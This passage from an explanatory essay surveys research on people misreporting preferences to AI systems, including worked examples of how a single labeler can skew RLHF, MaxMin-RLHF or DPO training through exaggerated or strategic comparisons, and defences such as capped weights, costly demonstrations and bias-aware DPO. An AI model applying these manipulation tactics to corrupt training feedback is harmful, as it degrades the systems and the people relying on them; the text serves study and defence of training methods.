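Ana and Ben can retaliate by putting B last. A and C then tie with six wins each, so the developer could end up training the chatbot to give C, even though all three labelers think C is worse than both A and B.

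Siththaranjan and colleagues took the incentive to misreport from voting theory and did not test it on labelers. Chloe knew which answer was B's main rival and compared every pair herself, whereas a real labeler sees a tiny share of the possible pairs. But Chloe could try the tactic without precise knowledge, by marking down any answer that looked like a serious competitor to the kind she favours.

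### How one labeler can mislead newer methods

Labelers may still be able to manipulate a system that tracks who gave each label and estimates each labeler's preferences separately. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined two methods that take this approach and found that labelers could manipulate both.

In one model, each of k labelers receives a fixed set of comparisons. Her reward from an answer is a weighted sum of its features, with weights that only she knows. An honest labeler chooses with the probabilities that her true weights imply, while a strategic one picks false weights and chooses as if they were hers. Each labeler cares about how the trained system behaves, and the developer wants to maximise the average reward across labelers.

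Suppose two labelers, Ana and Ben, compare answers that differ in technical detail and warmth. Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. Answer a has half a unit of each, while answer b has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. A method called Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises the sum of the estimated rewards, with some caution where data are scarce. If both labelers are honest, it chooses a, which is worth ½ to each of them. If Ana pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, a appears to be worth nothing to her. The apparent total is then ½ for a and ¾ for b, so the system chooses b and Ana gets ¾ instead of ½.

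MaxMin-RLHF instead tries to do as well as possible for the worst-off labeler. Suppose Ben now puts a weight of ½ each on detail and warmth. Answer a is still worth ½ to both labelers, and answer b is worth ¾ to Ana and ⅜ to Ben, so the system should choose a. But the same pretence makes Ana appear to get nothing from a, so the system chooses b because it appears better for the worst-off labeler. This rule therefore gives every labeler a reason to appear worst off.

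The damage can be much larger than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed a case in which one strategic labeler destroys almost all the social welfare that Pessimistic Social Welfare could have achieved. In a numerical version, a hundred labelers care about correct code, with a weight of 1, and Ana cares only about puns, also with a weight of 1. The system accepts weights of up to 100. One answer has a correctness of 0.9999 and no puns. The other is useless code with a faint pun, worth 0.01 to Ana, and many bullet points, which nobody cares about.

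The correct answer is worth 99.99 in total and the second answer is worth 0.01. Ana can't get the second answer chosen by exaggerating her love of puns, because it scores so low on puns that even a weight of 100 would add only 1 to its total. But it scores 0.99995 on bullet points, so if she claims a weight of 100 on those, its apparent value is 99.995. The system then chooses it, and total welfare falls from 99.99 to 0.01.

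Ana can make this claim using comparisons alone, because the system infers how strongly a labeler feels from how consistently she chooses. A labeler who gives correctness a weight of 1 will pick an answer with one unit of correctness over one with none about 73 per cent of the time. Ana can appear to have a far stronger preference by making the same choice every time. A developer could limit her influence by capping the weights. With a cap of 10, she could outweigh at most about ten labelers with ordinary preferences.

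### Why strategyproof rules miss compromises

Kleine Buening and colleagues then proved a limit on how well a method can perform if it is strategyproof, meaning that honesty is each labeler's best choice. With k labelers, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible social welfare in the worst case, no matter how much data it has.

The proof turns any election into an RLHF problem. Each candidate becomes an answer the chatbot could give, and each voter becomes a labeler who values her first choice at 1, her second choice at slightly less than 1 and everything else at almost nothing. The winner is the answer the chatbot gives after training. This procedure is a voting rule, and if the training method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the rule must then have a dictator or only two possible winners.

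Suppose Ana is the dictator, her favourite answer is at the bottom of everyone else's list, and her second choice is everyone else's favourite. The system gives her favourite, which produces a total welfare of about 1, when her second choice would have produced almost k. If the system can choose between only two answers, everyone may value both at almost nothing.

Using chance doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 100 labelers each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Choosing the shared answer gives a total welfare of 99. A system that follows a random labeler gives that person their favourite and the others almost nothing, for a total of about 1. A system that always chooses between the same two answers might include the shared one by luck, but this is unlikely when there are many possible answers.

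A system that is harder to manipulate has to ignore some of the information it would need to find a compromise. If it responded to labelers' claims about how good their second choices were, labelers could gain by understating how much they liked those choices.

The worst case is the least favourable set of preferences that the model permits, and it may differ between methods. The bound does not mean that a strategyproof system with 1,000 labelers would achieve a thousandth of the possible welfare in practice. If everyone agrees on the best answer, even a dictator will choose it, and adding more people with similar views does no harm, although 1/k keeps falling. The proof also lets labelers rank the answers in any order. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by restricting the problem and using a method based on medians, which makes honesty approximately optimal.

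### One labeler among thousands

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* reaches a more reassuring conclusion about ordinary RLHF, under different assumptions. In its model, the chatbot picks between two answers at random, with the probabilities that the scores imply, instead of always giving the answer with the highest score. If people ask it the same mix of questions as the labelers saw, everyone is on average exactly as well off as if the chatbot picked one labeler at random for each question and copied her choice.

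If the chatbot might copy a labeler's choice, she does best to choose the answer she really prefers. Chloe's trick fails here because every lie about A and C makes the chatbot slightly more likely to give the answer she likes less when it has to choose between those two. This version of RLHF is strategyproof if honest labelers always choose the answer they prefer. If they sometimes choose the other one, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, a labeler can still gain by choosing her preferred answer more consistently than she honestly would.

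These results suggest that manipulation depends heavily on how the developer uses the reward scores. If a chatbot always gives the top-scoring answer, a labeler has a reason to exaggerate just enough to push her favourite past its closest rival. A chatbot that picks answers at random in proportion to their scores removes that incentive, but it will sometimes give answers that most people dislike. Like any system that copies a random labeler, it can also miss a compromise that nearly everyone would accept.

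That weakness may matter less in practice than in the worst case. The same paper modeled each person's preferences using data from four domains: kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In all four, copying a random person lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. People disagreed about the direction of preferences in trolley problems and chatbot answers, but in the other two domains they mostly disagreed about how much each factor mattered. These losses depend on how well a few fitted features represent what people want, and the researchers did not observe anyone trying to manipulate a system.

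In the random-labeler model, a person's influence equals her share of the labels. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators, so each would have had about 0.04 per cent of the total influence if all had labeled equally. But a person's influence on one kind of question depends on her share of the labels for that kind. Someone who supplies half of the comparisons about tax law has half of the influence on how the chatbot answers tax questions, even if thousands of other people label everything else.

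A group can also have a large effect even when no single member does. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points. Those annotators may have been careless or unsure, so this is not evidence of strategic behaviour. But it suggests that developers can't rely on a large pool to cancel out a group whose answers lean the same way, as the answers of strategic labelers with a shared goal would.

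One person gains less by exaggerating as the group grows. If 1,000 people shared Ana's assistant, no single report could move its setting by more than 0.01. She might reasonably ignore so small an effect, but reporting 0 takes no more effort than reporting 2, so she also has nothing to lose by exaggerating. If everyone reasons the same way, the setting can still end up about two points away from the average of honest reports.

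## Do demonstrations that cost something keep people honest?

Ana could ask for 0 when she wanted 2 because her request affected her only through the average. Suppose the developer instead gives each of the three colleagues a private assistant for a week, sees what level of detail each one chooses, and then sets the shared assistant to the average. Ana can still choose 0 all week to pull the average down, but she will have to work with answers that are too short for her.

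A demonstration differs from talk because the demonstrator lives with its direct results. Someone who spends a whole hour on the kitchen to influence a household robot still has a dirty hall. Fickinger and colleagues express the trade-off as an objective. Each person i chooses the demonstration τᵢ that maximises

β·Rᵢ(τᵢ) + the expected value of Rᵢ(τ_R)

where Rᵢ is her reward, τ_R is what the system does later, and β is the weight she puts on the direct results of her demonstration. If β is zero, the demonstration is only talk, and Gibbard's theorem rules out almost every strategyproof method. The researchers call a method collegial if people earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions to make honesty worthwhile.

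### How much must the demonstration matter?

Suppose each person demonstrates a single action, and rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. Demonstrating anything other than her favourite action loses a person at least one point, and points lost this way count β times. She can gain at most M points, by moving the system from her worst outcome to her best. If β is greater than M, a false demonstration always loses her more than it can gain her. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, meaning a best choice regardless of what others do, whatever rule the system uses.

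If rewards can be any real numbers, a person may lose less than a point by giving a false demonstration. Fickinger and colleagues give the threshold as M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best and next-best rewards. With M at 10 and γ at 0.1, a person's demonstration would have to matter more than 100 times as much as the system's later behaviour.

These thresholds are correct for single actions, but the paper states them for tasks with many steps, where they are too low. Suppose a task has two steps with rewards of 0 or 1, so M is 1, and β is 1.5. Suppose also that an honest demonstration earns her 2 points but leads the system to earn her nothing, while a false one earns her 1 point and leads the system to earn her 2. Honesty gives her 1.5 × 2 = 3, and the false demonstration gives her 1.5 × 1 + 2 = 3.5. Over T steps the system's behaviour can be worth up to T × M, so β has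 to exceed T × M. For real-valued rewards, γ should be the gap in total reward between the best demonstration and the next-best, which can be much smaller than the gap at a single step.

Ties cause a smaller problem. If Ana likes two options equally, she will demonstrate whichever is more likely to win, which depends on what the other people do. She then has no dominant strategy, although she still never demonstrates an option she likes less.

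The thresholds are far higher than most rules need because they cover every possible rule, including very badly designed ones. Under the averaging rule, if Ana exaggerates by one point, the level of detail during her own week is a full point away from her ideal, but the shared setting moves by only a third of a point. If her dissatisfaction is proportional to the distance from her ideal, honesty is her best choice as long as the shared assistant will run for less than three weeks. With 1,000 colleagues, the limit would be 1,000 weeks.

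If small errors hardly bother people, some exaggeration remains. Suppose each person's loss is the square of the distance, and the shared assistant also runs for one week. Chloe, whose ideal is 7, would demonstrate 7.6 if the others were honest. That is much closer to her ideal than the 10 she reported when reporting caused her no direct loss. But no finite β would make her exactly honest, because on a continuous scale she can always exaggerate by so little that she loses almost nothing in the demonstration.

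Fickinger and colleagues also varied β in their simulated grid, where one person was strategic and the other honest. Once β was above 100, the strategic person had an incentive to be honest, and social welfare rose significantly. The figure of 100 doesn't test the thresholds, because the solver scored the robot's later behaviour by its squared distance from a target instead of by reward.

One suggestion is that Microsoft's chatbot Tay would have avoided its problems if it had learned from people's work accounts, where profanity has consequences. This would probably have deterred the pranksters, but it would also deter employees from expressing sincere, unpopular opinions. Consequences encourage honesty only if they are worse for false reports than for true ones.

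### Letting people operate the system first

In another 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues studied people who take turns operating a robot before it takes over. Their model adapts the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with different payoffs. Each person knows what every arm is worth to her, but the robot sees only which arm she pulls. After everyone has had T turns, the robot treats each person's most frequent choice as her vote and pulls the arm with the most votes.

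To change her vote, a person has to pull an inferior arm in about half of her turns. If her favourite is worth at least ε more than any other arm, this costs her at least εT/2. If no arm is worth more than C to her, the robot's pull cannot repay her more than C. Honesty is therefore her best choice if

T > 2C/ε

With C = 1 and ε = 0.1, each person needs more than 20 turns. Someone whose favourite is only 0.01 better than her next choice needs more than 200.

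The bound assumes that the robot acts only once after the trial. If it acts 1,000 times, the possible gain is 1,000 times larger, and each person in the example needs more than 20,000 turns. The bound also assumes that people don't react to each other's pulls. In the model, every pull gives everyone a reward, so Ana might make a false pull if it would persuade Ben to change his.

Long trials also delay the benefit of a shared system. Fickinger and colleagues point out that a robot under one person's control serves that person's preferences, not social welfare.

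### Voting by demonstrating

A demonstration can reduce manipulation even if it matters no more to the person giving it than the final outcome does. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random. Ana values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two voters split between her second and third choices. If she votes for her favourite, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4, so with an ordinary vote she gains by abandoning her favourite. If she also has to live with the option she votes for, for as long as she lives with the outcome, she does better by voting honestly. Her favourite then gives her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and her second choice gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

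The two papers disagree about how much this helps. Both consider every way of dividing one unit of value among the three options. The December paper reports that a third of these preferences are open to manipulation when voters only announce their choices, and a ninth when they demonstrate them with β = 1. The July paper instead reports that demonstrating protects a ninth of them.

The December figures are correct. A voter who only announces her choice can gain by lying if her second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true of a third of all possible preferences. If she has to demonstrate her choice, she can gain only if twice the value of her second choice exceeds the value of her favourite plus 1/3, which is true of a ninth. Requiring a demonstration therefore removes the chance to gain by lying for two-ninths of all possible preferences. A voter who can still gain does so only if the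 others happen to split between her second and third choices, so neither the third nor the ninth predicts how often people would lie.

Honest demonstrations can fail to reveal the best compromise, because they show only what each person likes most. Suppose Ana values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each demonstrates a favourite, so the system never learns that the middle option would give them 0.8 in total, compared with 0.6 for either favourite.

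Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a method that makes people work down their lists. The robot carries out a person's choice only if she has not chosen it before. An option gets one point for being someone's first choice, half a point for being a second choice, a third of a point for being a third choice, and so on. At the end, the robot picks an option with probability proportional to its points. The session may also stop after any round, and the robot then picks an option completely at random.

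People have reason to start with their favourites, because later rewards count for less and the session may end early. In the worst case, the best possible welfare exceeds what this method achieves by a factor that grows roughly as √(M log M), where M is now the number of options. A major drawback of this guarantee is that, with the stopping probabilities in the paper, the robot chooses completely at random in half of all sessions.

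### Paperclips with a biased system

In these examples, the system's goal is to serve everyone, but the paperclip game shows what a costly demonstration can do when the system has a different goal. Suppose the system values a paperclip at θ − b and a staple at 1 − θ + b, a bias of b towards staples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed only the case where b is zero, but the same arithmetic applies to a biased system. Assume that neither the person nor the system randomises, and that the system takes paperclips as a sign that the person likes paperclips.

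When a person makes one of each, θ averages ½. The system's estimated value is then 50 for the mixed batch and 90(½ + b) for 90 staples, so it makes the mixed batch only if b is at most 1/18, or about 0.056. As long as b is within that limit, all three lessons remain, and the person is as well off as with an unbiased system.

If b is larger, the system responds to one of each with 90 staples. People then stop making one of each, because anyone who prefers staples does better by making two staples, and anyone who prefers paperclips does better by making two paperclips. A person with a θ of 0.5 gets 46 instead of 51. Averaged over all values of θ, the loss is only about 0.27 on a total of 69, because only people who were nearly indifferent had made one of each.

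Two paperclips now imply that θ is between ½ and 1, with an average of ¾. The system responds with 90 paperclips if 90(¾ − b) is at least 50, which means b is at most 7/36.

| Bias b | Response to two paperclips | Response to one of each | Response to two staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/18 (0.056) | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples |
| 1/18 to 7/36 (0.194) | 90 paperclips | 90 staples, so nobody relies on it | 90 staples |
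| 7/36 to about 0.28 | 50 of each | 90 staples, so nobody relies on it | 90 staples |
| About 0.28 to 11/36 (0.306) | No stable response | 90 staples, so nobody relies on it | 90 staples |
| Above 11/36 | 90 staples | 90 staples | 90 staples |

From a bias of about 0.17, there is a second equilibrium in which the system answers two paperclips with only the mixed batch. Between about 0.28 and 11/36, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the system answers two paperclips with the mixed batch, some people who slightly prefer staples also make two paperclips, so the system does better with 90 staples. If it answers with 90 staples, only people who prefer paperclips make two of them, so the system does better with the mixed batch.

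Once b is above 1/18, the system's bias stops people from teaching it how close their preferences are, although nobody in this example pretends to prefer the wrong item. Having to make items doesn't prevent this. If the person could send free messages instead, the lessons would break down at the same two values, 1/18 and 7/36. Letting her make more items herself would not help either, because it would strengthen her reason to make the ones she prefers.

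### Exaggeration at a price

On a finer scale, a cost can make reports much more informative even though people still exaggerate. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) extended Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk with a cost that grows with the distance between a person's claim and the truth. In his model, nearly everyone claims more than the truth. The listener expects this and discounts the claims, so an honest person would seem to want less than she does.

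Suppose the tenant in the heating example first spends a trial period at the temperature she claims to like, and the landlord's system then chooses the temperature for a period that matters equally to her. Her favourite is between 16.5 and 26.5 degrees, and the system's target is still half a degree below it. In Kartik's equilibrium, most tenants spend the trial almost half a degree above their favourite. The system subtracts the exaggeration and works out their exact favourites.

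This stops working near the top of the dial. A tenant whose favourite is 26.4 cannot set the dial high enough to distinguish herself from someone whose favourite is slightly lower, so tenants with favourites above about 25.8 all choose 26.5. Kartik proved that some people always bunch at the top in this way, however much they lose by lying. The system's loss still falls from 0.016 with free talk to less than 0.0001. Tenants also do better, with a typical tenant losing about 0.005 over both periods, including the discomfort of the trial, compared with 0.018 with free talk.

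The benefit shrinks if the penalty for lying is smaller. If the trial matters half as much, a tenant has to exaggerate by about a degree to distinguish herself, and her total loss from discomfort doubles. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) studied a scale with no upper limit on what people can claim. Even a tiny penalty for lying then leads people to reveal everything they know, but as the penalty per unit of exaggeration shrinks, the exaggeration and the sender's total loss grow without limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel expect the sender to refuse to communicate if she can.

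A high cost of lying has a drawback when the honest report is an imperfect guide to what the person wants. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, a sender who faces a high cost stays close to the literal truth and so passes on any errors in the language. For example, a tenant who has a cold during the trial will turn up the heating. If her comfort that week matters a great deal to her, she won't give up the warmth to show what she usually likes.

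A developer may even do better by planning for false reports. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) gives the example of a buyer who wants to accept fresh or decent produce and reject rotten produce. A sale is worth 20 to the seller. Making rotten produce look decent costs her 10, making it look fresh costs 30, and making decent produce look fresh costs 10. If the buyer accepts everything that looks decent, the seller will disguise rotten produce. If the buyer accepts only produce that looks fresh, disguising rotten produce costs more than the sale is worth, but the seller still gains by making decent produce look fresh. The buyer then accepts the right produce only because the seller misrepresents decent produce, which costs her 10 each time.

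### Who has something to lose?

The more often a system acts after training, the less its users' own demonstrations matter to them compared with what it does later. A household robot that watches its owner clean for one hour and then cleans for an hour a day over ten years acts 3,650 times for that one demonstration. Under an averaging rule, large groups offset the resulting temptation to misreport, because each person has less influence. The temptation is strongest when a few people teach a system that will act many times, as when a few specialists supply most of the examples on tax law.

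Feedback with real consequences is also scarce. A labeler can compare hundreds of chatbot answers because she doesn't have to act on any of them. If she had to file her own tax return using the answer she preferred, she could make perhaps one comparison a year. And a developer cannot reasonably ask people to undergo different emergency treatments to show which they prefer.

Exaggerating is also easier for some people than for others. If Chloe is on holiday during the trial week, she can leave her private assistant at level 10 without reading a single answer. Ana uses hers all day, so she has more reason not to exaggerate. The system will then follow Chloe more closely, although she may care less about the result. Some people will also accept a loss to influence a system, as participants in the ultimatum experiments did when they gave up small sums to teach an AI fairness.

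*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analysed signals from people who differ both in what they would naturally do and in how easily they can do something else. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about who can easily game the system and less about what they would naturally do. Showing the same actions to more observers can also make those actions less informative to the original observers. If a company starts using a week of employees' assistant settings to train its other products, employees have more to gain by distorting the settings, which may then become a worse guide to their preferences even for the assistant.

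## Can a system see through misreports by modelling the incentive?

Suppose a company's AI system shares out computing time, and every employee asks for one hour more than she needs. A developer who knows this can have the system subtract an hour from each request, which gives each employee's exact need. But if employees lose nothing by asking for more, those who expect the subtraction will raise their requests, as the tenants did with their thermostat.

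People exaggerate by a predictable amount if exaggerating has a drawback for them, as it did for most tenants when they had to live through a trial period. For example, an employee who has to justify her request in writing will pad it until another minute is no longer worth the trouble. Subtracting an hour from everyone's request doesn't change how much she pads, because asking for an extra minute still gets her the same extra time. If all employees pad by the same amount, the system can subtract the padding and learn exactly what each one needs.

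Modelling the incentive fails when some people exaggerate more readily than others. A request for six hours may come from someone who needs five or someone who needs three, and knowing the average exaggeration doesn't tell the system which. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) build on their work on such muddled signals to ask how much weight a system should give them.

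### Giving manipulable reports less weight

In Frankel and Kartik's model, the system grants βx + β₀ hours to someone who requests x. The weight β is the extra time she gets for each extra hour she requests. Her request is

x = η + mβγ

where η is what she would request if it made no difference, γ is how readily she exaggerates, and m is how easy exaggeration is for everyone. The system tries to grant an amount as close as possible to η, which here is her true need. A higher weight makes people pad more and also widens the differences in padding between them.

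Suppose employees' needs have a standard deviation of one hour. When the weight is 1, their padding has the same standard deviation and is unrelated to their needs. Before the scheme starts, the developer collects honest requests, finds that each extra hour requested reflects an extra hour needed, and sets the weight to 1. Employees then start padding. Even if the system subtracts the average padding, it does no better than if it gave everyone the same amount.

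If the developer refits the weight to the new requests, it falls to 0.5. Employees then pad less, so the next refit raises it to 0.8, and further refits settle at 0.68, the weight that best fits the requests it leads employees to make. But Frankel and Kartik prove that a developer who can commit to a weight should choose a lower one, 0.59 in this example.

| How the developer sets the weight | Weight | Typical error |
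|---|---|---|
| Ignores requests | 0 | 60 minutes |
| Fits it to honest requests | 1 | 60 minutes |
| Refits until it settles | 0.68 | 34 minutes |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 32 minutes |

Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 wastes almost no information, because 0.68 was the best fit and small departures from a best fit do little harm. But it immediately reduces the differences in padding, which makes the requests more informative.

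The gain over refitting is only two minutes here, but it can be much larger if the people with the smallest needs exaggerate most. Frankel and Kartik describe extreme cases in which refitting is barely better than ignoring the data, while commitment is almost perfect.

The promise is hard to keep. At a weight of 0.59, the requests become reliable enough that the best-fitting weight is 0.74, so a developer who retrains the system on recent data will be tempted to raise the weight. Employees who foresee this will go back to padding their requests more. Competition adds to the temptation, since a bank that underweights credit data will lose out to banks that do not. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government might have to impose the lower weight in such markets.

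The best weight can be higher than the naive one. If the employees with the least to do have the most time to pad their requests, padding narrows the gap between large and small requests, and the system may have to widen it again. If padding varies a quarter as much as need and the two have a correlation of −0.9, the best weight is about 1.24. A developer therefore needs to know which employees exaggerate, as well as by how much.

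### Planning for people who imitate others

The viewer who closed her app to avoid ads gained because the service chose its best response to the preferences she displayed. The service can protect itself by announcing in advance how it will treat those preferences. Suppose half of its viewers, like her, would give up 0.1 per clip by staying, and the other half, the picky viewers, would give up 0.99. If the service takes behaviour at face value, everyone acts like the picky viewers and it earns 0.01 per clip. If it shows ads on 90 per cent of clips regardless of how viewers behave, it loses the picky viewers, who were worth almost nothing to it, and earns 0.9 per clip from each of the others, or 0.45 on average across all viewers.

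Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) studied more flexible policies of this kind in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*. The leader knows what types of follower exist and how common each is, but not which type it faces. It announces a menu that states, for each type a follower may appear to be, what the leader will do and how a follower of that type will respond. The follower then chooses a type to imitate and must respond as that type would.

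In their example, a ranger patrols one of two areas, and a poacher attacks one of them. Type A poachers value the wildlife in area 1 far more than that in area 2, while type B poachers value both equally. The types are equally common. If poachers were honest, the ranger would do best to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time against type A and half of the time against type B, for an average payoff of 1/4. But a type A poacher can act like type B, wait until the ranger patrols area 1 only half of the time, and then attack there, which reduces the ranger's average payoff to 0.

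The ranger can prevent this by patrolling area 1 just over half the time against anyone who appears to be type B. Real type B poachers then prefer area 2, which makes almost no difference to the ranger. A type A poacher must now attack area 2 to pass for type B, and he would rather be honest. The ranger's average payoff is 1/4 − 1/400, so she recovers nearly everything she had lost to the deception. The best single patrol schedule for all poachers would have given her 0.

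Finding the best menu is difficult when there are many types. Gan and colleagues prove that, with n types, no efficient method can guarantee much more than 1/n of the best possible payoff unless P = NP. A leader can get 1/n of it by planning for only one well-chosen type. The problem becomes manageable if there are few types, or if the leader randomizes between several outcomes for each apparent type and requires the menu to make honesty every type's best choice. Randomizing can also improve the leader's payoff. In another poaching example, it raises the ranger's average payoff from at most 1/3 to 2/3.

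The researchers also simulated randomly generated games, in which a leader who naively trusted deceptive followers usually did almost as well as one facing honest followers. Some of the deception helped the leader, as when the horror fan hid her liking for comedies. The loss from naive trust grew with the number of follower types and was clearer when the types differed in how far their interests conflicted with the leader's. Random games are a poor guide to any particular product, but the results suggest that a developer should estimate the damage from misreporting before building an elaborate defence.

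A leader must also know how common each type is. Suppose the picky viewers would give up only 0.5, instead of 0.99, by staying. The service could then keep everyone by showing ads on half of the clips, which earns 0.5, or keep only the tolerant viewers by showing ads on 90 per cent. The second option earns more only if picky viewers make up less than four-ninths of the audience. The service cannot learn this share by watching viewers who are already pretending, so it needs other evidence.

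### When the system's own statistics make lying worthwhile

In all these cases, the system's objective differs from the person's. *The Model Selection Curse* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) shows that a person may gain by lying even when the system's objective is the same as hers. She reports a trait, and the system uses data about other people to predict what someone with that trait would like. It uses penalised regression, which ignores traits unless their apparent effect is large enough to justify the added complexity. The penalty guards against overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones.

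Suppose a fitness app chooses how long a workout should last. The ideal is 21 minutes for people who run regularly and 20 for everyone else. The app has one figure for the ideal length from a runner and one from a non-runner. Each figure has an 80% chance of being 1 minute too low and a 20% chance of being 4 minutes too high. The app takes running into account only if the two figures differ by at least 5 minutes.

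The app takes running into account only if the runner's figure is too high and the non-runner's is too low. It then estimates that runners want 25 minutes and other people want 19. A new user who runs and wants 21 will get 25 if she is honest and 19, which is closer to what she wants, if she says she does not run. In every other case the app ignores running, so the lie does no harm and she should always say she does not run.

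Eliaz and Spiegler compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is likely to be the person who overestimated the prize. Here the trait matters only when the data have exaggerated it. They prove that honesty is best in this setting if errors are equally likely in either direction, or if there is no penalty. More data does not necessarily remove the incentive to lie. With the same 5-minute threshold, the runner would still do better by lying however many people the app had sampled, although she would gain almost nothing because the app would so rarely use the trait.

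*On incentive-compatible estimators* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2022) shows that when there are several traits, a user can benefit from lying even if the data contain no errors. Suppose running adds 5 minutes to the ideal workout, while a bad knee and poor sleep each subtract 4. The app's data include equal numbers of people with every combination of these traits, and the app again ignores effects smaller than 5 minutes. It therefore doesn't adjust for each user's knees or sleep, and instead subtracts their average combined effect, 4 minutes, from everyone's workout. A user with none of the three traits wants 30 minutes but gets 26. If she claims to be a runner, she gets 31.

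Under their assumptions, ordinary regression without a penalty gives people no reason to lie. Neither does ridge regression, which shrinks every estimated effect but drops none. The researchers also apply their results to people who delete cookies, the files a website uses to see which sites they have visited. If a user expects each site she has visited to shift her ideal content by the same amount on average, deleting her cookies can get her better content only if she has relatively few of them.

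When a system considers a great many traits, however, a larger penalty can discourage misreporting. Caner and Eliaz (2021), in *Non-Manipulable Machine Learning*, studied the lasso, a form of penalised regression whose penalty grows with the size of each estimated effect. If the penalty is too small, the lasso may include many irrelevant traits, and a user who expects this can gain by denying that she has them. They prove that honesty is best in large samples if the penalty stays above a threshold and few enough traits matter. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. Caner and Eliaz (2024), in *Should Humans Lie to Machines?*, extended the result to some nonlinear models.

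A developer can't tell whether users are lying just by looking at their reports. Caner and Eliaz point out that if half of all users have a trait and everyone lies about it, half will still report having it. The developer has to examine the system's method instead, and can fix it without changing users' motives, because users don't want to deceive a system that predicts well.

### Mistaking honest people for strategic ones

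A correction for exaggeration harms people who were not exaggerating. Suppose half the employees who request computing time pad their requests by two hours and the other half are honest. If the system subtracts the average padding, one hour, from every request, the honest employees end up an hour short and the others still get an hour too much. The honest employees then have a reason to start padding.

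A system can also misjudge people who are trying to help it. Milli and Dragan proved that, in common-payoff games, expecting teaching from someone who isn't teaching is a worse mistake than failing to expect it from someone who is. They also tested the idea on data from 60 people who moved across a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them 2 points when they stepped on it, and they knew which colours were safe. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group also earned money for the points of a learner, who would watch their route and then cross a different grid.

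The researchers then had two simulated robots infer from these routes which colours were safe. One interpreted the routes literally, and the other interpreted them as attempts to teach. As the theory predicts, the second robot did significantly worse with people who weren't trying to teach than the literal robot did with people who were. But even with people who were trying to teach, the second robot did no better than the literal one, and if anything slightly worse.

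Part of the reason is that people taught in different ways, and some hardly taught at all. The behaviour of only 70 per cent of the second group fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone simply heading for the goal. When the researchers simulated a population with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot was hardly affected. The mixture explains only some of the gap, because the robot that expected teaching was still more accurate than the literal robot in the simulation.

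When that robot used a mixture of the two models, it predicted people's moves far better than with either one alone, but its inferences were no more accurate. Milli and Dragan prove that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring what people want. In their example, the robot assumes that two goals are equally common when one is twice as common in the data. An inaccurate model of behaviour happens to offset that error, so replacing it with an accurate one makes the robot's inferences worse. A developer who judges models of strategic users only by how well they predict clicks may therefore choose the wrong one.

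The participants had no reason to mislead the robots, unlike the viewers who wanted fewer ads, so these results do not mean that a system should always take people at face value. The literal assumption is safer when most people want the system to learn the truth, but it becomes dangerous when they gain from its mistakes.

### Estimating each labeler's bias

A developer may be able to correct for labelers' biases without knowing their motives. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on labelers' comparisons without a separate reward model. The developer names an attribute that should not influence the chatbot, such as answer length. The method then estimates how strongly each labeler favours answers with that attribute. If a labeler who likes long answers picks the longer one, the chatbot learns less from her choice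 than it otherwise would, and if she picks the shorter one, it learns more.

The comparisons show how labelers' biases differ, but not how much bias they share. Suppose Ana's choices fit a bias of 2 towards long answers and Ben's fit a bias of 1, with length worth nothing. The same choices fit equally well if Ana's bias is 1, Ben has none, and length is worth 1. Ferrara and colleagues prove that no amount of such data can show which explanation is right. By default, their method keeps the attribute about as common as it was before training. The developer can instead set a target, for example that half of the answers should have the attribute. Either choice is a judgment about how the chatbot ought to behave that can't be derived from the labels.

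In one test, the researchers simulated labelers with known biases towards answers signed with names that suggest a particular gender or race. The chatbot initially used each kind of name equally often. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of the favoured kind to 0.96, and the new method removed 81 to 95 per cent of that shift. In another test, with judgments from 227 real annotators, the new method removed about half of the length that DPO had added to answers. The quality of the answers, as judged in the tests, did not fall.

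The method assumes that the developer knows which attribute to correct for and that each labeler's bias is fixed, so it doesn't model a labeler who adapts to the correction. If she openly favours long answers, the method will largely discount this as bias. But in the test with real annotators, an answer counted as long only if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as its rival. A labeler who wanted longer answers could therefore favour those that were only slightly longer, and the method would not discount her choices. She could also favour something that usually came with length but that the developer had not named, such as bullet points. In the simulated test, when the researchers named only one of the two attributes, the chatbot still picked up the other, and the method removed only part of the bias it was meant to correct.

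## Can a training rule without payments make honesty the best choice?

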